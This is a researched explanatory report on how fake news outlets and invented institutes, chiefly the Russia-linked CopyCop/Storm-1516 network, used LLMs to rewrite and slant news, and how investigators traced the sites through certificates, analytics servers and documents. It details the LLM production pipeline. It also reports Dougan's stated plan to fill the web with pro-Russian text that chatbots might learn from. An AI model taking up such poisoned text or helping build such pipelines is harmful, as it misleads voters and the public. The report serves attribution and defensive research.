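# Fake news outlets and invented institutes in the 2024 influence campaigns, and how researchers attributed them

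## What are fake-institution networks, and what does it take to attribute one?

A fake-institution network is a set of websites that pose as news outlets, think tanks or campaign groups that do not exist, while the people running them stay hidden. Several such networks were active in 2024, when the United States, Britain, France and many other countries held national elections. Their operators wrote or rewrote much of the material with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text from written instructions. University researchers, security companies, journalists and governments tried to work out which sites belonged together, who ran them and who paid for them.

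Fake-institution networks are a form of influence operation, an organised attempt to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a study for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga and its Ukrainian counterpart, defines the term more broadly, as any coordinated activity that aims to change what an audience thinks or does for the influencer's benefit. That definition doesn't require concealment, so it would also cover an ordinary advertising campaign. Concealment matters here because there would be nothing to attribute without it.

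Operators hide behind invented people and invented organisations. A sock puppet is an invented person controlled by someone else, such as a journalist with a stolen photograph or a voter on social media who is really an employee in another country. A fake institution is an invented newspaper, news site, think tank or campaign group, created to lend authority to what appears under its name. Each makes the other more believable, because sock puppets can fill a fake newspaper's bylines and the newspaper gives them an apparent employer.

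An invented outlet differs from a clone, which copies the name and design of a real one. A clone borrows a reputation that may have taken decades to build, but it needs a web address that resembles the real outlet's, and the real outlet can announce that the clone's articles are forgeries. Nobody can issue that denial for an invented outlet, but its operator has to build a reputation from nothing. That takes a plausible name, a history, a staff and above all a steady supply of news, which LLMs made cheap to produce. Some operators use both methods. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), a security company's study of a Russia-linked network it named CopyCop, lists a copy of the BBC's website beside invented papers for Boston, Miami and London.

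### Narrative laundering

A false story on an unknown website persuades few people, so operators try to get someone readers already trust to repeat it. This is usually called narrative laundering, by analogy with money laundering. Linvill and Warren (2023) divide it into three stages in *Infektion's Evolution*. In placement, the operator first publishes the false story. In layering, more credible outlets repeat it, and each repetition makes the source harder to see. In integration, credible sources endorse it and real people spread it widely.

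Linvill and Warren's model case is Soviet. The placement step was an anonymous letter that the Indian newspaper *Patriot* printed on its front page on 17 July 1983, under the headline "AIDS May Invade India". The writer, whom the paper presented as a well-known American scientist and anthropologist, claimed that the Pentagon had created AIDS through biological weapons experiments at Fort Detrick in Maryland. According to Linvill and Warren, the Soviet security service, the KGB, had set up the *Patriot* years earlier to spread pro-Soviet propaganda.

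Layering came two years later. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) recounts that on 30 October 1985 the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* ran an article called "Panic in the West" and cited the *Patriot* in support. Soviet readers now saw a claim from an Indian newspaper that rested on the word of an American. In 1986 the retired East German biologist Jakob Segal and his wife Lilli presented the story in scientific form in a brochure, which circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare. The East German security service, the Stasi, said it had helped copy and distribute the brochure. African journalists reported the Segals' findings, and the claim spread to the press on other continents.

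By then the KGB no longer had to promote the story itself. In The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, the historian Douglas Selvage describes its satisfaction that foreign journalists were picking up the story unprompted. In 1987 the *CBS Evening News* reported the accusation without asking the American government for a response. Bailey (1987), in *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation*, reported that the story had appeared in major newspapers in more than 50 countries. She was a State Department official and hardly neutral, but the KGB's own messages to its allies also describe wide dissemination.

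The attribution has gaps. The earliest archival proof of a KGB campaign is a telegram to Bulgarian State Security dated 7 September 1985, according to the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*. The telegram refers to reports in the Indian press as facts already published, but it does not show that the KGB wrote the 1983 letter. Given the newspaper that printed the letter, KGB authorship is a reasonable suspicion, and Selvage thinks the campaign most likely began in 1983, but no document confirms this. The KGB's foreign intelligence archive has never opened to researchers, and the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch destroyed its own file. The Stasi called the campaign "Denver". The codename that most accounts use, "Infektion", appears nowhere in the surviving East German or Bulgarian files on it.

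Linvill and Warren argue that digital publishing and AI have since changed the last stage most. The KGB had to wait for a broadcaster like CBS to carry its story, but an operator today can build what looks like a mainstream American news site and deliver the story directly to the target audience. Linvill and Warren call this constructed integration, though an invented newspaper has no credibility until real readers, journalists or politicians accept it.

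### Endless Mayfly, a predecessor without AI

Operators were forging news sites well before generative AI. In *Burned After Reading*, a study from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Lim, Maynier and colleagues (2019) traced a network they named Endless Mayfly from April 2016 to November 2018. They found 135 false articles, 72 lookalike domains, 11 sock puppets and one invented organisation, the Peace, Security, and Justice Community. Most of the domains imitated well-known news outlets. One spelled Bloomberg with a "q" in place of the "g", and others used foreign characters that look almost identical to the letters they replaced.

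The network got its name because its operators deleted articles once they had attracted attention and redirected the links to the real outlet, so anyone who checked later landed on a genuine news site. The network fooled professional journalists at least once. In 2017 Reuters reported that six Arab countries had asked FIFA to take the 2022 World Cup away from Qatar, based on a forged article under the name of the Swiss news site *The Local*. Reuters withdrew the story after other outlets had repeated it.

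Lim and colleagues concluded with moderate confidence that Iran or an actor aligned with it was responsible for Endless Mayfly, though early commentators had suspected Russia. The articles attacked Saudi Arabia, Israel and the United States but never Iran, and some would have hurt Russian interests. The websites that republished them most often belonged largely to a network that other investigators had already tied to Iran. One sock puppet, "Mona A. Rahman", used a letter from the Persian alphabet when writing to a Saudi dissident in Arabic. Yet the Endless Mayfly domains shared no registration details or IP addresses with the republishing sites. Citizen Lab could identify which sites belonged together far more precisely than who had built them, and the people behind them remained unknown.

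### The three claims in an attribution

The claim "Russia ran these websites" combines three findings: that certain assets (sites, accounts and invented people) belong together, that a particular operator runs them, and that a sponsor, in this case a government, pays for or directs the work. Evidence that settles one of these can be useless for the others. If two newspapers share a technical account, one person or team probably controls both, but the account may not include a name. A name on a registration record points to an operator but doesn't show who funds the work. To identify the sponsor, investigators need something like a contract, a bank transfer or an instruction.

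Recorded Future gave different levels of confidence for its claims about CopyCop. It judged that the same operators "almost certainly" owned the twelve sites and "very likely" worked from Russia, but it saw only a "realistic possibility" that Russian government bodies gave the network strategy, support or oversight. A headline that calls CopyCop a Russian government operation therefore presents a realistic possibility as almost certain.

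Researchers can also firmly identify an operator whose assets form several distinct sets. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a Brussels research group, treats the clones known as Doppelganger, a family of invented news brands called RRN, and a campaign called Undercut as separate clusters with different tactics and channels, although one Russian company, the Social Design Agency, ran all three. Other investigators use the name Doppelganger for both the clones and the invented brands.

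To describe degrees of state sponsorship, Smith and colleagues adapt a ten-step scale that the scholar Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. Towards the lower end, a government knows of an operation and ignores it, or encourages it by repeating its stories. Further up, officials coordinate informally with the people running it or, higher still, give them covert technical or tactical help. At the top, the government orders proxies to do the work or has its own staff do it. Evidence gets harder to find with each step, because anyone can see an embassy repeat a story, but a chain of command seldom leaves public traces.

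Investigators describe their remaining doubt about an attribution with confidence grades borrowed from intelligence agencies. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) follows American usage. High confidence means the judgement is solid and based on good information, though it may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but too thin or poorly corroborated to justify high confidence. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or questionable. The grades don't mean exactly the same thing in every organisation, so Smith and colleagues want every investigator to define them and to grade separate parts of a network separately.

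### The kinds of evidence

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) sorts the evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual types. Microsoft and Recorded Future both use versions of this scheme. Technical evidence consists of the traces that websites and accounts leave on machines and in public registers.

Behavioural evidence shows how the operators work, including when they post, what they copy and which accounts repeat which. For example, Smith and colleagues describe a false report of a clash between Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers that appeared in at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets. The supposed source was a propagandist's channel on the messaging service Telegram, but the state news agency TASS published the story before he did. That order suggests central coordination, though it does not identify the coordinator.

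Contextual evidence covers the content and the politics, including the language, target, timing and who stands to gain. It is the easiest kind of evidence to collect and, on its own, the easiest to misread. Microsoft points out that several countries often want the same things, and that states have run "false flag" campaigns designed to look like someone else's. EU DisinfoLab (2026) also warns analysts, "Endorsement is not attribution!" When a state broadcaster shares an article from an obscure site, it may be helping its own operation or merely using a convenient story.

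Companies hold another kind of evidence in their user records. A social media platform can see the email address and internet connection behind an account. An AI company can see a user's prompts, the text its model returned and where the user connected from. These records can link a published article to the account that requested it. Outsiders can rarely make that link themselves or check a company's claim to have made it. Smith and colleagues complain that platforms announce attributions without the technical data behind them. Each company also sees only what happens on its own service.

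Leaked and legal documents are the most direct evidence of who the sponsor is, because contracts, invoices, internal messages and court filings can show who asked for the work and who paid. Smith and colleagues rate financial evidence among the strongest and scarcest kinds, since obtaining it often requires a company's cooperation or police powers. One weakness of leaks is that somebody chose what to release.

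### The traces a website leaves

Most investigations of fake newspapers start with technical traces that anyone can look up. A website's owner rents its domain, the name visitors type, from a company called a registrar. A public lookup service called WHOIS lists the registration date, the registrar and sometimes the owner's name. Many owners hide their names, often for innocent reasons, but the dates can still help. If ten "local papers" for ten cities were all registered in one week, that is a reason to look further.

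A website is stored on a hosting server, a computer that sends its pages to visitors. Other computers find the server by a number called an IP address. Two sites at one address may have the same owner or only the same hosting company. When Smith and colleagues looked up a Russian foundation set up by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, they found about 1,700 other websites at its IP address. They read this as a possible sign of infrastructure for mass operations, but cheap hosting normally puts many customers' sites at one address, and they concede that many harmless sites share such features. Many owners also put a service such as Cloudflare in front of the server, so outsiders see Cloudflare's address instead.

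A TLS certificate (called an SSL certificate in older texts) is a file that lets a browser encrypt its connection to a site and check that it has reached the right domain. One certificate can cover several domains, and the applicant normally has to prove control of each. A certificate that covers two supposedly unrelated newspapers is therefore strong evidence of a link between them, although some hosting companies put unrelated customers on the same certificate. Public logs keep a history of certificates, so researchers can still find the link after an operator tries to remove it.

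A web-analytics identifier is a code in a web page that specifies which account receives the page's visitor statistics, so sites with the same code report to the same account. Two sites are unlikely to share a code by coincidence, but someone who clones a page may copy the victim's code along with it.

Each trace has some innocent explanation, so careful investigators look for more than one. After the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, searched for the substitute domains through which they still reached European readers. It counted a domain as RT's only if at least two indicators matched, such as an IP address and an analytics code. This rule works well as long as the matches are rare and independent. A shared popular registrar and a shared crowded server would also count as two matches, but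 they prove very little about who runs a domain.

### The main cases of 2024

The people who discover a network usually name it, so one operation can go by several names. Microsoft uses Storm-1516 for a Russian operation that stages false stories and Storm-2035 for an Iranian group of fake American news sites. The Doppelganger operation became public in 2022, and the US Justice Department seized 32 of its domains in September 2024.

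| Network | Apparent country | Invented identities | Exposed by, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Russia | *DC Weekly*, *The Miami Chronicle*, *The Boston Times*, *London Crier* | Linvill and Warren, December 2023 (*DC Weekly*); Recorded Future, May 2024 (wider network) |
| Storm-1516 | Russia | Staged witnesses, such as a supposed Cartier intern; spreads stories partly through CopyCop sites | Linvill and Warren, December 2023 |
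| Doppelganger | Russia | News brands such as RRN, beside clones of real outlets | EU DisinfoLab, September 2022; US Justice Department, September 2024 |
| Storm-2035 | Iran | *Nio Thinker*, *Savannah Time* | Microsoft, August 2024 |

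## How did one fake Washington newspaper become a network of AI-written news sites?

DC Weekly looked like a small right-leaning newspaper in Washington. Its logo showed the Capitol, and its page design came from a commercial template. The operators claimed on its "About Us" page that it had begun as a weekly paper more than 20 years earlier. Linvill and Warren, the Clemson University researchers who exposed the site in December 2023, found that no such paper had existed. The site went online in April 2021, at a web address that other news-related sites had used until late 2018. Early hosting and registration records connected it to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016.

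### The invented staff

DC Weekly listed 17 journalists, several credited with thousands of articles each, but none appears to have been real. "Jessica Devlin", the senior political correspondent, had supposedly joined in 2016, five years before the site went online. Her photograph showed the bestselling author Judy Batalion, and the operators also used it for a second reporter, "Mandy Lewis". They used a photograph of a male German IT professional for "Tina Morris", a crime reporter.

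Two of the profiles led to real journalists. The "Nina Foster" profile showed the face of Sonja van den Ende, a Dutch journalist whom pro-Russian outlets often cite, and its contact link went to van den Ende's email address. The "Paul Martin" profile showed the face of George Eliason, an American who reportedly lives in Donbas in eastern Ukraine, and linked to his X account. Linvill and Warren suggest that both may have appeared under their own names in an earlier version of the site, and that the operators later changed the names but missed some other details. DC Weekly republished articles by both of them and kept a "Russian News" heading in its menu until October 2023, so it may have begun as an openly pro-Russian site and only later posed as an American one.

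### From copying to rewriting

By mid-November 2023, DC Weekly had published more than 40,000 stories, nearly all of them taken from other outlets. The first came from Reuters, and later ones from CNN, the *Daily Mail* and RT. After a long pause in the second half of 2021, the operators drew mainly on RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. They published about 400 stories a week for more than a year.

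Copied articles are easy to recognise because anyone can find the original by pasting a sentence into a search engine. They also refer to the outlet that first ran them. The operators seem to have used an automatic find-and-replace to swap the source's web address for their own, but this left other references in place. Some articles still advertised discounts for readers of "sites like Gateway Pundit". Others mentioned "DC Weekly's Jim Hoft", although Hoft founded The Gateway Pundit.

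On 20 September 2023 the operators changed their method, and DC Weekly began carrying more than a hundred stories a day whose wording appeared nowhere else. The stories averaged about 200 words, opened with an introduction and ended with a summary. Most used the same images as a Fox News story from the same day. Linvill and Warren concluded that an LLM was rewriting Fox News, and LLM comments left in a few articles confirmed it. An LLM can follow a general instruction to leave out every network and author, whereas find-and-replace only catches names listed in advance.

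### The production line

Linvill and Warren, and later Recorded Future, reconstructed the process from the published articles, mostly from traces the operators had failed to delete.

The process started with somebody else's article, which for DC Weekly usually came from Fox News, though an LLM also translated pieces from Russian outlets such as the state news agency RIA Novosti. Translation may have come first, since on 2 May 2023 the site carried what looks like a shortened English version of an article van den Ende had published in Dutch the same day. The list of sources grew along with the network. By June 2024 it included Breitbart, the *New York Post*, the *Washington Examiner*, *The Epoch Times* and the Russian news agency TASS, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024).

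A model then scored the article's importance. Three DC Weekly articles, each scored 75, ended with a "score explanation" that the operators had overlooked. One article was about alleged abuses at the American tax authority, and its explanation was that the story could affect public trust in government. Another was about a threat to police officers, which the model rated as significant but unlikely to matter outside the United States. The third covered the Republicans' prospects in the 2024 elections. Linvill and Warren infer that the operators used the scores to choose what to publish. Scoring would have helped them avoid items that would look odd in another newspaper, such as those about Fox's own presenters. The score needed for publication is unknown because rejected articles were never published.

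Next, an LLM rewrote the article with a set slant. DC Weekly's operators told it to favour Republicans, Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis, cast Democrats, large corporations and drug companies as villains, and be cynical about American support for Ukraine. A Fox News report on the Senate's dress code, for instance, gained a complaint that the rules "only apply to some and not others". The operators seem to have used much the same instructions for every subject, so dozens of stories about the war between Israel and Hamas included irrelevant remarks about drug companies. On the first day, a weather report on Hurricane Lee became an attack on Fox for profiting from fear, and a report on a 9/11 ceremony appeared under the headline "Reflecting on 9/11: Hollow Words and Cynical Remembrance". Linvill and Warren think poor results like these may have led the operators to add the scoring step.

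Later sites slanted their stories to suit their audiences. On Great British Geopolitics, the model rewrote stories from the French outlets *La Croix* and TV5Monde to attack President Emmanuel Macron's policies from a conservative, working-class point of view.

The last step was publication under an invented byline. Recorded Future found that the sites it tracked in early 2024 each seemed to upload articles automatically every 60 minutes. The whole process took less than a day. On 16 May 2024 *The Epoch Times* reported a warning by Senator John Cornyn about terrorism, and by the next day two of the network's sites, Flyover Beacon and Harrisburg Chronicle, had each published the story with a different headline and text.

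Direct evidence of the software came much later, in November 2026, when hackers published data from Dougan's computers. The data included a simulation of a program he had developed to spread disinformation articles in bulk using AI, as Bernhard reported in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (2026) for the German investigative outlet CORRECTIV.

### Filler and staged stories

Most of the network's articles were ordinary news with a political slant, published mainly to make its sites look like working newspapers. The operation's real purpose was to spread a much smaller number of false stories, which people planned and staged. Recorded Future describes these stories as manually crafted. They usually came with invented evidence, such as a video of a supposed witness or a forged document.

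DC Weekly carried twelve such stories between 31 August and 8 December 2023. In one, a witness accused Prince Andrew of abusing children during a secret visit to Ukraine. In another, men posing as Hamas fighters thanked Ukraine for weapons. DC Weekly also published claims that an American charity was harvesting Ukrainian soldiers' organs and that President Volodymyr Zelensky secretly owned two yachts worth $75 million. Most of the videos featured actors who appeared to be African or Arab, which made the stories more credible in Africa and the Middle East and harder to connect with Russia. The first story ran about three weeks before the switch to AI rewriting, so the operators didn't need an LLM to stage and launder a false story. The LLM mainly made the site where they published it more convincing.

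As of early June 2024, nearly all of the network's AI-written filler articles had received little or no amplification on social media. The operators could still use them to hide the staged stories from investigators, and Recorded Future expected them to do so once their new sites were established. In January 2025, Dougan spoke openly at a round table in Moscow about another use for such articles, influencing AI models by filling the web with pro-Russian text that chatbots might find or learn from.

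The two kinds of content have since become harder to separate. In June 2025 a site called Silver City News published an "exclusive" about an enormous Russian attack supposedly planned against Ukrainian cities. The article ended with an AI model's note on how it had rewritten the text, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The operators had evidently begun to use AI for at least some of the false stories too.

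### The Cartier purchase that never happened

The best-documented of the twelve stories concerned Olena Zelenska, the Ukrainian president's wife. On 30 September 2023 a YouTube account called "Marshall Leonard" posted its only video. In it, a woman with a West African accent said she had been an intern at the jeweller Cartier in New York when Zelenska came in to shop during her husband's visit to the United Nations. The woman said that Zelenska got angry with her and insisted that the shop fire her, but that she had kept a copy of Zelenska's receipt. The video showed the receipt, for $1.1 million, just long enough for viewers to take a screenshot.

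On 2 October NetAfrique, a French-language news site in Burkina Faso, reported the woman's claims. Within hours at least four other African news sites published versions, all with the video as their only evidence. The first version in English appeared in *The Nation*, a Nigerian newspaper, which listed it with other "sponsored content", suggesting that somebody had paid for it. A reader who followed a link from social media would not have seen that label.

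DC Weekly ran the story on 3 October under Jessica Devlin's name and presented it as a possible misuse of American aid. The same day, an X account called "Woke Martin" began promoting *The Nation*'s version. The account had posted nothing before that week, and all 306 of its followers were empty accounts. It mentioned the story nearly a dozen times in replies to right-leaning influencers. One of those influencers, "Lord Bebo", shared the story the next day in a thread that drew almost 750,000 views.

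The story spread widely on 4 October. A post by another X account, "Megatron", gained 10,000 reposts and more than a million views, and a Russian-language TikTok post passed 1.5 million views. More than three dozen Russian news outlets carried the claim that day and the next, and the Russian embassy in London shared it on 5 October. People posted the story in English on X more than 20,000 times. By then Western news organisations had started to debunk it. On 7 October the Italian news site *Open* showed that the woman was a student and salon manager living in St Petersburg, and had never worked for Cartier.

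Linvill and Warren concede that nobody can measure with confidence how much DC Weekly contributed to any of the stories. In this case, it was the only outlet with an apparently American audience that they found carrying the story, and they present it as the final stage of the laundering. But the "Megatron" post and the Russian outlets credited *The Nation*, and "Woke Martin" had also promoted the Nigerian version. *The Nation*, a real newspaper that seems to have accepted payment, may therefore have helped this story more than DC Weekly did.

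Some of the staged stories spread much further than others. Linvill and Warren counted the English-language posts about each story in the month after it appeared. They found at least 40,000 about Zelensky's supposed yachts, while their minimum was 35 for a claim that a murderer in Brussels had fought for Ukraine's Azov unit. JD Vance, then a senator, repeated the yacht story when he explained his opposition to more aid for Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation.

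### New papers in 2024

Mike Wendling of the BBC reported on Dougan and DC Weekly in December 2023. By 13 January 2024, the operators had responded by smearing Wendling on a site that imitated the BBC's. They also launched new papers, some with names close to those of American newspapers that had closed. By the spring, Recorded Future was tracking twelve CopyCop domains aimed at the United States, Britain and France. Excluding DC Weekly, these had published more than 19,000 articles by March.

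Like DC Weekly, the newer sites carried staged stories. On 1 April 2024 the *London Crier* claimed that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, King Charles's former residence, for £20 million. One social media post about the claim got more than 250,000 views in a day.

Recorded Future published its findings on 9 May 2024. The operators registered another 120 domains, nearly all of them between 10 and 12 May, when several of the older sites also went offline. Registering so many domains from the day after publication looks like a reaction, though the operators may already have planned new sites for the American election. They also moved most sites from servers in Russia to servers in the United States.

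The 120 domains were aimed almost entirely at the election. Some had generic political names, such as Conservative Camp, Republic Rally and Purple State Post. Others posed as local papers, including one for the capital of each of the seven battleground states: Phoenix Patriot, Atlanta Observer, Lansing Tribune, Carson Dispatch, Raleigh Herald, Harrisburg Chronicle and Madison Gazette. The operators invented more than 1,000 journalists for the new sites, an average of at least eight per site. By late May the network's articles mentioned Trump about 47 times as often as Macron, and Joe Biden about 21 times as often.

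### The 2024 election stories

The best-known false stories about the election came in the autumn. YAC News' unsigned article *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) lists smears against Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, the Democratic candidates for president and vice-president, as well as videos staged to show people destroying votes for Trump.

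The attack on Harris followed the Cartier method closely. In early September 2024 a site posing as a nonexistent San Francisco television station, KBSF-TV, published a video of a woman who claimed that Harris had left her paralysed in a hit-and-run in 2011. Microsoft attributed the story to Storm-1516, the wider Russian operation. The operators launched their main story about Harris on this newly created site, not on any of the 120 domains they had registered in May.

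In an October video, a man impersonating a former pupil of the school where Walz had taught accused Walz of sexual abuse. Later that month another video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal ballots marked for Trump. Local election officials said the ballots were fake, and American security agencies attributed the video to Russian actors within a day or so.

Dougan's part in the campaign against Harris became public before the vote. Belton (2024), in *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show*, reported for *The Washington Post* on Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. According to the documents, he worked directly with Russian military intelligence on false stories and deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) directed at her campaign.

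### Germany, then France

The network's next large batch of sites was in German. Recorded Future's *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025) dates the first of them to November 2024, when Germany's governing coalition collapsed and its parties agreed on an early election for the following February. Recorded Future counted 94 sites. A joint investigation by CORRECTIV and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 102 in essentially the same network, according to Reuters' *Russia-linked AI websites aim to dupe German voters, study finds* (2025).

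Gnidaproject, a third partner in that investigation, noted in *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network* that the sites resembled those made for the American election. The operators used mostly the same material across the sites and had an LLM reword it for each one. According to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, many of the German sites had not yet published any false stories when the investigators found them. They were a reserve that the operators could use closer to the vote.

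In 2025 the operators turned mainly to France. Recorded Future's September report attributes at least 200 new websites to them since January and adds the German ones to reach a total of more than 300 for the year, though some of the German sites date from 2024. The 141 sites counted for France include more than 30 mirrors, which are extra addresses showing the pages of another site in the network. The operators set these up to keep the content online if they lost an address, so the number of distinct French outlets is closer to 100.

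| Sites created | Number counted | Audience | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 1 (DC Weekly) | United States | Linvill and Warren |
| By spring 2024 | 12 | United States, Britain, France | Recorded Future |
| May 2024 | 120 | United States, before the election | Recorded Future |
| From November 2024 | 94 to 102 | Germany | Recorded Future; Reuters |
| January 2025 | 35 | United States | Recorded Future |
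| February to June 2025 | 141, including mirrors | France | Recorded Future |

By the time of the September report, only six of the 35 American sites had carried an original false story or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 kept republishing rewritten news. An unused site costs the operators little, and it has an archive of ordinary articles by the time they need it.

The operators also began to invent other kinds of organisation, including a fact-checking service called Truefact, with pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, and a separatist movement for the Canadian province of Alberta, with its own TikTok and YouTube accounts. A French royalist party that nobody seems to have mentioned online was probably theirs too. They put more work into the videos on the French news sites. Courrier France 24, for example, had its own logo and television-style graphics.

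### The network in 2026

CopyCop was still supplying websites for Storm-1516's stories in November 2026, according to YAC News. Public exposure and sanctions don't seem to have slowed the wider operation. In December 2025 the European Union sanctioned Dougan, and Germany formally blamed Russia for using Storm-1516 to interfere in its election, as The Moscow Times reported in *Germany Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Air Safety, Election Interference* (2025). In the first quarter of 2026 the operation produced false stories twice as fast as a year earlier. Bloomberg identified more than 190 false stories since August 2023. Several dozen of those from early 2026 were about Hungary, which held a parliamentary election that spring, and more than 25 were about Armenia, which was due to vote in June.

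NewsGuard's figures are much lower because it counts only claims it has debunked itself. For 2025 it attributed 24 false claims to the covert operation Storm-1516 and 15 to the state outlets RT and Sputnik combined, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop*.

Later in 2026 the operation turned to the German state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, as Hock reported in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (2026). In October it released fake videos that accused three Democratic candidates for the US Senate of violence or sexual assault. For two of the videos, it took genuine broadcasts by local television stations and replaced the words with synthetic speech. Both stations denied the reports.

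Dougan was doing badly by then. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), published by the Russian investigative outlet *The Insider*, describes hacked messages that show him short of money, quarrelling with his superiors, complaining about Russian internet censorship and threatening to move to Belarus. But the operation has never depended on him alone. The people who make its videos probably work from an office in St Petersburg, about 600 kilometres from Dougan in Moscow.

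## How were the CopyCop sites traced to each other and to Moscow?

The investigation began with the question of who owned DC Weekly. In December 2023, Linvill and Warren published four pieces of evidence linking the site to Dougan, and noted that Kyle Ehmke, a threat-intelligence researcher, had already written about such connections on Twitter. Over the next two years, other researchers, journalists and governments found several hundred related sites and connected Dougan to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The evidence about the sites came mostly from public traces that anyone could check, while the evidence about the GRU came mostly from documents and intelligence that few people have seen.

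### Four links to Dougan

When DC Weekly went online in April 2021, it shared an IP address with many other sites, and Linvill and Warren found that all of them were affiliated with Dougan. They included his personal site (badvolf.com), a gossip site about the Florida sheriff's office where he had worked, two sites that marketed his books, and Falcon Eye Tech, a firm offering "off-shore security monitoring services".

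Unlike a shared commercial server, this one seems to have hosted no strangers' sites, so one person or team probably ran it. Whoever ran it did not necessarily write everything on it, though, and Dougan did host sites for other people. VIGINUM, the French government's service for detecting foreign online interference, named some of them in a May 2025 report published by its parent body, the SGDSN. They included Mike Jones, another American exile in Russia. After the two men fell out, Dougan said some of the network's domains were Jones's work. Jones has since debunked several of Storm-1516's stories.

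An early WHOIS record named DC Weekly's owner as "Mark Dugan". People can register a domain under almost any name, but an enemy of Dougan's would have had little reason to frame him with this one, because DC Weekly was then an obscure site that copied Reuters.

DC Weekly also shared a TLS certificate with Falcon Eye Tech. Since the machine hosted many of Dougan's sites, the certificate was presumably his and not a hosting company's. It adds less to the evidence from the IP address than it might seem to, because both links could result from his administering the machine.

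The last link was an author name shared by DC Weekly and Falcon Eye Tech, which both ran on the publishing software WordPress. The first author on each site was called "Devlin", the surname of DC Weekly's invented senior correspondent. The match could be a coincidence. A web designer could also have carried the name over by copying one finished site to start the other, but that would still mean the same designer worked on both.

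Together, the four links are strong evidence that Dougan at least built and hosted DC Weekly, but none of them points to a sponsor. Linvill and Warren wrote of "likely links to the Russian government". That judgement must rest on other evidence, such as the stories' content and the Russian outlets that spread them.

### Three certificates and one analytics server

In March 2024, Recorded Future continued the search by looking for domains that shared certificates, starting from DC Weekly and The Miami Chronicle. One certificate covered DC Weekly, a site called Clear Story and trk.falconeye.tech, a subdomain belonging to Dougan's security firm. Another covered The Boston Times, the Chicago Crier and a San Francisco paper. A third covered The British Chronicle, the London Chronicle and Great British Geopolitics.

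The certificates therefore produced three unconnected groups. Recorded Future noticed that another Falcon Eye subdomain, monitor.falconeye.tech, redirected visitors to The Boston Times. This was weak evidence of a connection between Dougan's firm and the American papers, since anybody can redirect their own domain to a site they don't control. Certificate dates also matched across the groups. On 17 March 2024, for example, new certificates appeared for The Miami Chronicle, The Boston Times, the San Francisco paper and two of the British sites. Certificates often renew automatically, so shared dates are only supporting evidence.

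The best evidence came from Matomo, a free program that counts a website's visitors and lets the site's owner keep the figures on their own server. The operators had installed it at trk.falconeye.tech. Whenever someone opened The Miami Chronicle, a script on the page made the visitor's browser send a request to that server. The request contained the page's title, "The Miami Chronicle – Giving the Florida News since 1937", although the operators had registered the newspaper site's domain only that February. It also contained a site number, 3, which Matomo used to record the visit under the right site.

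Recorded Future then sent the server its own requests with different site numbers. The server returned the code 204 (success) for valid numbers and 400 (bad request) for the others. The numbers from 1 to 12 were valid, and Recorded Future matched each one to a domain by checking which number each site's pages sent. DC Weekly was number 1 and Clear Story number 2. Number 12 was XposedEm, a forum where one of the three active users was "BadVolf", Dougan's usual handle. The BBC imitation was not on the server, so these twelve sites differ slightly from the twelve that Recorded Future listed as the CopyCop network.

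Each of these sites had its own number, which an administrator has to set up on the server. Careless cloning can't explain this, because a copied page would keep the original's number. Dougan also doesn't appear to have been selling a statistics service to the public, since all twelve numbers belonged to CopyCop sites or to the forum. He could still have been a technician looking after the sites for a client who supplied the articles.

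Other investigators also give this kind of evidence the most weight. In *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), the Digital Forensic Research Lab treats shared tracking codes, author accounts and email addresses as strong signals because they reflect an operator's deliberate choices. It counts shared IP addresses, design themes and images as supporting signals. It treats a shared hosting company or a popular plugin only as context, and never groups sites on that basis alone.

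### The server in Moscow

Although Cloudflare masked the addresses of most CopyCop sites, Recorded Future found the machine behind the British Chronicle and monitor.falconeye.tech. It cites records from Censys and Shodan, services that contact addresses across the internet and store the responses. One address, on the network of a Moscow telephone company, returned a page titled "The Boston Times". The machine's earlier hostname was bbc-uk.news, the domain of the fake BBC site that had smeared Mike Wendling. The machine thus connected a British paper, an American paper and the BBC imitation, which the certificates had not linked.

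The CopyCop sites were also connected to Dougan's personal projects. XposedEm, advertised as "Immune to US Subpoena and FBI", was on the same machine. From about the end of March, monitor.falconeye.tech led to a video-sharing site with clips from Dougan's YouTube channel, pirated films and material in Russian. An account there, "Masha", probably belonged to his translator.

The address shows where the server was but doesn't identify its operator, who could have been in another country. Since Dougan was living in Moscow, the simplest explanation is that he ran the sites from there. The server's location doesn't establish whether the government was involved, because Dougan would probably have kept a server in Moscow whether he worked for the GRU, for a private patron or for himself.

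### Sorting the evidence

To reach a judgement, Recorded Future sorted its evidence using a framework that Pamment and Smith wrote for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom), and added a category for earlier reporting.

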